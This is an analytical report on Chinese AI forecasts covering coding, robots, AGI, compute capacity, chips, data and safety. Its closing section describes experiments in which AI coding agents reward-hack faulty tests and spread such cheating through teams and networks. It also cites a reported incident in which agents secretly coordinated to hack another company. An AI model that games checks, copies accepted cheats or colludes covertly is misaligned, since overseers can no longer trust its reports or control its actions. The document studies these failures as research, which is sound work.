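Tian's coding forecast is the easiest to test, though it has changed. In the white paper, Wang and colleagues wrote that programmers would now leave 80% of their code to language models, and called this a new "80/20 rule". In January 2026 Tian predicted that AI would independently meet 80% of software development needs by 2030. People would describe what they want in ordinary language, and an agent would write, test and deliver the program. He expects the market for AI coding tools to grow from $6.2 billion in 2024 to nearly $100 billion in 2030, or about 59% a year.

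The two 80% figures measure different things. The first comes from SenseTime's assistant Raccoon, which reportedly raises efficiency by just over 50%. That would cut the time a job takes by only about a third. Both figures for Raccoon can be true if writing code takes up about 40% of a programmer's time, because removing 80% of that saves about a third of the total.

AI's share of code has already passed 80% at one company, Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, put it at 90% in October 2025. The white paper was right about the direction, but Tian was out of date when he wrote in January 2026 that coding tools mainly completed code. Two years earlier, his own group had described Raccoon as helping with requirements, design, testing and fixing bugs.

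Amodei's figure is the share of code that AI writes, not the share of Anthropic's software needs that it meets without people. If AI wrote 90% of the code for ten projects, but an engineer on each one decided what to build and checked the result, AI would have met none of the ten needs on its own.

Anthropic is also unusual because it makes the model, its staff know how to use it, and it has more reason than most companies to use it everywhere. A bank whose programs date from the 1980s would find the change harder. The amount of code is a poor measure of success anyway, since a model may write a long program where a short one would do.

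How much supervision an agent needs depends on the task. Yang says agents can now finish complicated tasks independently, and models can already optimise calculations on Nvidia's chips automatically. An optimised calculation is easy to check by testing whether it gives the right answer in less time.

Yang warns that an agent may keep working without making progress if it has no goal it can verify. Agents are well suited to programs with clear tests, but not to programs for customers who don't yet know what they want.

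Tian could still be right about 2030, especially if he counts small programs that nobody would have paid for in the past. A shopkeeper who asks for a tool to sort receipts has a development need, and cheap AI will create millions of such requests. Handling 80% of those requests would be much easier than handling 80% of the work software companies do today.

### Jobs and robots

Tian expects people who know an industry to replace specialist programmers, and the programmers to become software architects and product managers. If a team has ten programmers and one architect, the programmers can't all move up unless companies want far more software. His argument about falling costs suggests why companies might, but he doesn't estimate how many programmers would find such jobs.

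He expects robots to take over repetitive and dangerous physical tasks first, leaving people with more creative work and more decisions. As robots become common, the cost of producing one more item or service would approach the cost of its energy and raw materials, making delivery, cleaning and care much cheaper. He imagines robots such as Tesla's Optimus helping older people at home. His account leaves out the costs of repairs, supervision and insurance, which matter most in home care because a robot's mistake could injure someone.

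Robots also lack training data. In 智东西's account of the panel, Zhao said a robotics team with 100,000 hours of data had been impressive a year earlier. By July 2026 people were talking about several hundred thousand hours, but that was still far too little to train a robot model to the level GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, reached in language.

Lin, who chaired the panel, thought the early 2023 fear that AI would take people's jobs may have been exaggerated, because so far AI had mostly changed how people work. He gave no employment figures. In the white paper's cases, teachers are freed to prepare courses and influencers still choose what to publish, which fits his impression. But the cases don't cover the people who might have lost work, such as the marketing agencies.

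### AGI without a date

Tian has said little about AGI. The white paper calls language models a new entry point to "AGI services", which makes AGI sound like something companies already sell. In his 2026 answers, he doesn't use the term but writes about world models, which he thinks will let AI simulate the basic workings of the universe. As an example of progress, he says Grok, the model from Elon Musk's xAI, can find errors in circuit diagrams and repeatedly improve the design of AI chips. That would be useful, but reading a diagram is a different skill from learning how objects move.

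His book *AI商业进化论* (roughly "The Evolution of AI in Business") is meant to explain "four laws" of AI's development, but the publisher's description doesn't list them. Web and news searches found no list either, and no definition or dated forecast of AGI by Tian.

Zhang Yaqin, who heads Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research, did give dates. In *人工智能发展的一些观点* (June 2024), he predicted AGI within 15 to 20 years, or between 2039 and 2044. He divided the path into stages, each ending when AI passes what he calls a "new Turing test". He expected AI to handle language, images, sound and video within five years, act in the physical world within ten, and work with living bodies and brains within twenty. He also expected new designs to overturn today's main model architectures within five years.

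Zhang defines AGI unusually broadly. Many people would use the term for a system that could do most intellectual work on a computer, which is closer to his first stage, due by 2029. He also wrote before reasoning models sped up progress, so his date for AGI is more informative about robots and biology than about office work. Even so, his forecast is easier to check than Tian's. For example, he predicted that 10% of new cars in 2030 would be able to drive themselves without human help in defined conditions, whereas Tian didn't specify whether his forecast about devices covered only new ones.

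Lin's views are closer to Tian's. In 雷锋网's interview, he pointed to a potted plant in his office and asked the reporter to describe the exact position of every leaf, which a person can see at once but can't fully put into words. Many systems attach a separate image encoder to a language model, and Lin argues that detail is lost as pictures pass through the encoder. SenseTime therefore trains a single model on pixels and words together. He sees the same weakness in coding, where web pages made by language models are easy to recognise and look much worse than a good designer's.

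The plant example shows that language is a poor way to record a scene, but it doesn't show how much vision an AI needs to reason, or whether it must learn to see and speak in the same network. Lin noted at the panel that nearly all the most advanced models can already interpret images. SenseTime also has a commercial reason to favour vision, which has always been its greatest strength.

The other scientists on the panel disagreed about what was missing, according to 智东西. Qiu Xipeng of Fudan University thought intelligence still depended on language, and that models mainly lacked an understanding of the situations they were in. Zhao agreed with Lin, noting that cheetahs learn to hunt without words. Zhang Xiangyu, chief scientist at the AI developer StepFun, thought the choice between language and vision mattered less than whether a model could keep learning. He said a coding agent is impressive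 on the first day but hardly better months later, whereas a new intern may start badly and improve quickly. He doubted that giving the agent external notes would be enough, comparing it to a student who takes excellent notes but can no longer form memories.

If he is right, the kind of world model Tian describes wouldn't be enough either. A robot could learn about gravity and friction in training and still make the same mistake in the same kitchen every day.

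## What does his account imply for risk and for the pace of AI in China?

In the white paper, Wang and colleagues also want China to build a few large computing centres near the main economic hubs to train the biggest models, and smaller "nodes" in regions with enough industry to use them. A shared network would move work between the centres and the nodes. They say local governments should decide from the start who will run each centre and who will use it. They want more of the machines to contain Chinese chips, because they treat this as a matter of national security. They also want inference to become cheap enough for a very large market.

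Some of the nodes are tiny. SenseTime and a district of Chongqing planned a centre with 100 petaflops (0.1 exaflops). When the white paper appeared, they had finished 30 petaflops, equivalent to roughly a hundred of Nvidia's A100 chips. Training a model the size of GPT-3 in about a month would take around ten times as many. A small centre can still be useful. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), where two of the white paper's writers worked, says in *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (November 2025) that around 100 petaflops is enough to run models or to adapt those with up to tens of billions of parameters, while training the largest from scratch takes a cluster of 10,000 advanced chips.

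### More compute than anyone forecast

Wang and colleagues cited IDC's forecast that China would have 1,117 exaflops of AI compute in 2027. China passed that about two years early. According to CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026), the National Data Administration counted 1,590 exaflops at the end of 2025. Zhou and Zhao (2026) report in *我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS* that the industry ministry's figure for the end of September 2026 was 2,592 exaflops, up 146% in a year.

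Official counts of China's AI computing capacity in June 2026 differ by about 10%. The ministry gave 2,185 exaflops (Zhou and Tang, 2026, *我国智能算力规模达2185EFLOPS*), while the head of a national data institute gave 2,400 (Internet Info Agency, 2026). The difference doesn't matter much because IDC's forecast was wrong by far more. China added about 1,540 exaflops in the year to September, almost nine times the yearly average IDC had expected.

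So the supply of compute in China is no longer growing linearly either. But its growth of about 2.5-fold a year is close to the 2.6-fold that Epoch AI reports for the world, which suggests that China is roughly keeping its share of the world's compute.

### Who uses the centres?

CAICT found that use of the centres varies widely, and that those led by local governments or state-owned investors most need to deliver more value. It describes a habit of focusing on building centres and neglecting how they are run, though it thinks this is starting to change. Wang and colleagues had warned against this two years earlier. Their advice was sound, but many local governments seem not to have followed it.

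CAICT gives no national rate of use, but it names some successful centres. One in Ningbo has run at more than 80% since 2023, and one in the small city of Lichuan passed 80% within three months of offering DeepSeek's models. The white paper has a similar figure for Fujian. These are showcases, though, and Li Guojie estimated a rate of only 10–15% for centres that mainly serve companies.

The ministry's own measure is more favourable, but it counts a rack full of idle machines as occupied. Zhou and Tang report that 71.4% of the rack space in China's computing facilities is occupied by this measure. Even busy machines run well below their rated speed, and CAICT regards 40–50% of that speed as a good result for a training cluster. A centre that reaches 45% of its rated speed delivers 36% of its official capacity if it is busy 80% of the time, and about 7% if it is busy 15% of the time. The 2,592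 exaflops figure is therefore a poor guide to how much AI work China gets done.

Low use also undermines the economic case for building computing centres. Wang and colleagues cite an estimate by the State Information Center, a government research body, that each yuan invested in a centre brings 2.9 to 3.4 yuan of growth in the core AI industry and 36 to 42 yuan in related industries. Taken literally, this means SenseTime's 5.6 billion yuan centre in Shanghai should have brought related industries more than 200 billion yuan. The estimate also assumes that the centre runs at 80% of capacity. If the benefit falls in proportion to use, a centre running at 15% would bring related industries seven or eight times its cost, which still looks optimistic.

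The white paper's remedy, a network that sends work to idle machines, now exists in several cities. By late 2025, Wuxi's platform had connected 20 centres with 3,555 petaflops and served 17 companies in deals worth 24 million yuan. That is little business for so many machines, though the centres may have other customers.

Linking distant centres for training looks more feasible than it did when the white paper came out. CAICT reports that China Unicom, a state-owned telecoms operator, trained a model across machines 300 kilometres apart and kept more than 95% of the performance of a single cluster. Li had described a kilometre or two as normal. But China Unicom sells network connections, and its test doesn't show that dozens of small centres with different chips could work together equally well. In April 2026, CAICT's *智能算力服务研究报告* still listed incompatible equipment, network bottlenecks and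 the mismatch between supply and demand as constraints on the industry.

Tian's main theme is the spread of AI through traditional industries. In the November 2025 report, manufacturing accounted for only 4% of the use of AI compute, compared with 53% for internet companies. Yet Zhou and Tang report that more than 30% of China's larger manufacturers now use AI. These figures can both be true if most manufacturers use AI lightly, for a single inspection line or an office assistant, as is probably the case.

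### Electricity is not the scarce part

In his 2026 answers, Tian argues that electricity gives China a fundamental lead in AI. He takes this argument from Elon Musk, along with the claims that China can install 1,500 gigawatts of solar power a year and that it will generate three times as much electricity as the United States by 2026.

The solar figure is about five times too high as a measure of installations. China added roughly 280 gigawatts in 2024 and a little over 300 in 2025, and its total installed capacity at the end of 2025 was only about 1,200. The figure he gives is closer to the annual capacity of Chinese solar factories, which export much of what they make. The comparison with the United States is also exaggerated. China generates a little over 10,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year and the United States around 4,400, a ratio of about 2.4. To reach three, China would have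 needed to raise its output by more than a quarter in a year, and its growth is usually nearer 5%.

Even so, Tian is right that China has plenty of power for AI. If panels average 13–19% of their peak output, 300 gigawatts of new solar supplies 39–57 gigawatts around the clock, given enough storage. China's AI machines need much less. Their 2,592 exaflops are equivalent to about 2.6 million Nvidia H100s, at about a petaflop each, which would draw about 4.5 gigawatts including servers, cooling and other overheads. Even if Chinese chips needed three times as much power for the same work, the total would be under 14 gigawatts.

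The same calculation shows why electricity alone can't give China the lead. China could power several times as many AI chips as it has, but it lacks the chips, especially the best ones. In Guancha.cn's *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026), Cai Cuihong, a professor at Fudan University, calls advanced chips China's most conspicuous bottleneck. She includes in this the factories that make them, the fast memory beside them and the software that runs on them. The United States restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment in 2022 and added high-bandwidth memory in 2024.

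Cheap power helps a country with weaker chips because it can afford to run more of them. Huawei connects 384 of its Ascend chips so that they work almost as one machine. CAICT reports that China Telecom has trained a model with a trillion parameters on Chinese chips, so these chips are good enough for serious work. Chinese suppliers sold 820,000 AI chips in 2024, or 30% of the Chinese market, up from 15% a year earlier. Those percentages count units, and the suppliers' share of computing power is smaller because their chips are weaker.

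Wang and colleagues made domestic chips sound more established than they were. They wrote that developers had built or adapted more than 30 large models for Ascend, nearly half of China's large models. Elsewhere they counted more than 300 Chinese models by November 2023, which would make Ascend's share about a tenth. The first figure came from a July article, when there were fewer models, but they used it at the end of the year as if it were current.

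Inference is a more promising use for these chips than training. The white paper cites an IDC forecast that inference will take 72.6% of China's AI compute by 2027. CAICT describes how engineers in Guangdong made a large DeepSeek model run 2.5 to 4.3 times faster on Huawei's chips by improving the software alone, which is as good as buying more than twice as many chips. But inference depends heavily on fast memory, so the American controls affect it too.

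### Chinese data and the gap with American models

Chinese developers also have less high-quality text in their own language. *突破人工智能大模型的“数据瓶颈”* (Li Xingteng, Feng Feng and Huang Liqiang, 2025) cites an estimate that there is about eight times as much English material as Chinese. Chinese developers have still built large datasets, since a model can learn physics or programming from English text. CAICT reports that Alibaba trained its Qwen3 model on 36 trillion tokens.

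Specialist records are harder to replace. Lin Tao (2025), in *我国AI训练数据生产流通的制约因素与应对策略研究*, describes Chinese training data as poor in quality, small in quantity and scattered. Hospitals, courts and schools hold reliable records, but each region sells access to its public data on its own terms. Developers generally need permission to use copyrighted material, and privacy law requires a degree of anonymity that small firms struggle to guarantee. Changes in technology also make old data obsolete. When some Chinese self-driving companies moved to a new kind of model, they could use only about 2% of the road data they had collected.

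Tian tells companies to connect their own data, which avoids most of these problems but leaves each company with only its own records. A hospital could adapt a model to its own scans, but it would need scans from many other hospitals to learn about a rare disease. Lin wants regulators to loosen the rules on what goes into a model and concentrate on what comes out. That would speed up AI development but somewhat weaken the privacy that Wang and colleagues want to protect.

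People disagree about how much all this holds back Chinese models. In January 2026, Tang Jie, whose company Zhipu had just listed in Hong Kong, told a conference that the gap with American models "may not have narrowed", according to Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models*. Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen, said one reason the gap might persist is that Chinese teams use most of their compute to serve existing customers, whereas OpenAI has enough left over to explore new designs.

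By August, Cai thought the gap was narrowing. She cited Kimi K3, a Chinese model that combined low prices with strong results on complicated tasks, but added that its developers, in their technical report, ranked it behind the best closed American models. Her view is compatible with Tang's, since seven months is a long time in this field. Both put American models ahead, but neither gives a measurement of the gap.

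It may matter for Tian's argument if Chinese models stay slightly behind. At the January conference, Yao Shunyu, who had moved from OpenAI to Tencent, gave reasons on both sides. He imagined an engineer with ten tasks a day. The best model gets nine right and a weaker one gets five, so the engineer has five jobs to repair instead of one. Companies will pay for the best model for work like that, because a lower price won't make up for the mistakes. But Yao also thought that putting today's models to better use could bring 10 or even 100 times the return without any improvement in the models themselves, which is close to Tian's view. Last year's model can be good enough for a shop that wants product descriptions, though probably not for a software company.

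### Safety as a matter of clean data

The white paper's account of risk is short. Wang and colleagues write that biased training data leads to biased output, and that cleaning and labelling the data will improve a model's performance and its "value alignment". They also worry about leaks, such as a programmer uploading a company's code to get better suggestions, or a marketer uploading its customer records. They suggest that companies train their staff, keep track of the open-source AI they use, and consider setting up teams for security, privacy and ethics.

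This is sensible advice for a company buying a chatbot, but it treats alignment as something developers put into a model by choosing its training data. Li Xingteng and colleagues take a similar approach with a more political aim. They argue that models trained on English text will inevitably fit mainstream Western values better, and they want more text that reflects Chinese values. Both approaches are concerned mostly with a model's output.

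At the January conference, Lin Junyang described "behavioural safety" as a bigger concern than unsafe content, because future agents will act without waiting for a person to ask. In answers from the same month, Tian describes agents that order goods and write software, but his only comment on safety is that hospitals and others trading small models should protect private data.

Neither of Tian's two main texts discusses people losing control of AI or using it to cause a catastrophe. This is weak evidence about his views, because the company that interviewed him asked four questions, none about risk, and the white paper was about infrastructure. He also co-directed a university centre on AI ethics, so he may well have dealt with these subjects elsewhere.

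Zhang Yaqin has been much more explicit. In a 2024 text published by his institute, Tsinghua AIR, he compares the possible danger from AI to that of nuclear weapons and pandemics. He wants governments to require registration of any system above a certain level of ability, including open-source copies and models derived from it. He also wants them to set red lines and be able to immediately shut down any system that crosses one, along with all its copies. He says organisations building the most advanced models should spend 10% of their investment on studying the risks.

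With registration, a government would at least know who has a powerful model. Shutting down every copy is much harder if the model is free to download. Zhou and Tang report that people have downloaded Chinese open-source models more than 10 billion times, and anyone can run a copy on a private computer without the developer's permission. Zhang's red lines would therefore be hardest to enforce on the free models that Tian praises for spreading AI. A government could still test a model before its release, when there is only one copy.

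### Cheating among agents

Wang and colleagues expected groups of models to be safer. They wrote that agents and similar systems could share results, learn quickly from one another and strengthen safety and ethics. Later evidence suggests that sharing results makes them less safe, at least when those results include cheating.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with a faulty test that a correct program would fail. The instructions forbade writing a program just to fool the test, but an honest agent could submit correct work anyway or report the fault. Agents using one of OpenAI's models cheated 7% of the time when working alone, and 94% of the time when working in teams and after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted.

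The agents used the same model in both cases, so the difference can't have come from its training data. Training still matters, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. But a model needs to learn what to do when others break a rule and get away with it, and removing false or biased text from its training data wouldn't teach it that.

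Catching cheats didn't stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw them also cheated. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each able to see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheat. Where honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheats rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds.

Tian's network of trading agents could have the same weakness. Suppose a supplier's agent is paid when the records show a delivery has arrived, and it discovers it can mark deliveries as complete before the lorry leaves. Other agents that see the records may learn to do the same. Payment by result, which Tian also expects, could encourage this cheating. When Vaid told agents working alone that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 that weren't told this.

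The experiments have limits. All the tasks were programming problems, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. None of the agents in the large networks cheated when they moved on to a second problem. Rival companies would also hide most of their records from one another, which should slow any spread. But groups of agents have already caused trouble outside experiments. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson describes OpenAI agents that secretly coordinated to hack another company, and argues that agents that are safe individually often aren't safe as a group.

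In one experiment by Vaid's team, warnings reduced the number of agents that cheated from 61 of 80 when nobody objected to 12 after one honest agent had warned them and 2 after a second warning. Warnings worked much less well once the system had accepted a cheat, and 82% of agents then still cheated after being warned. A trading network would therefore need to catch the first false delivery by checking that the goods have arrived before it pays. It would also need someone to hold responsible. Zhang proposes that every agent should have an identifiable person or organisation behind it, so a supplier would have to repay the money even if its agent had learned to cheat from another party's agent.
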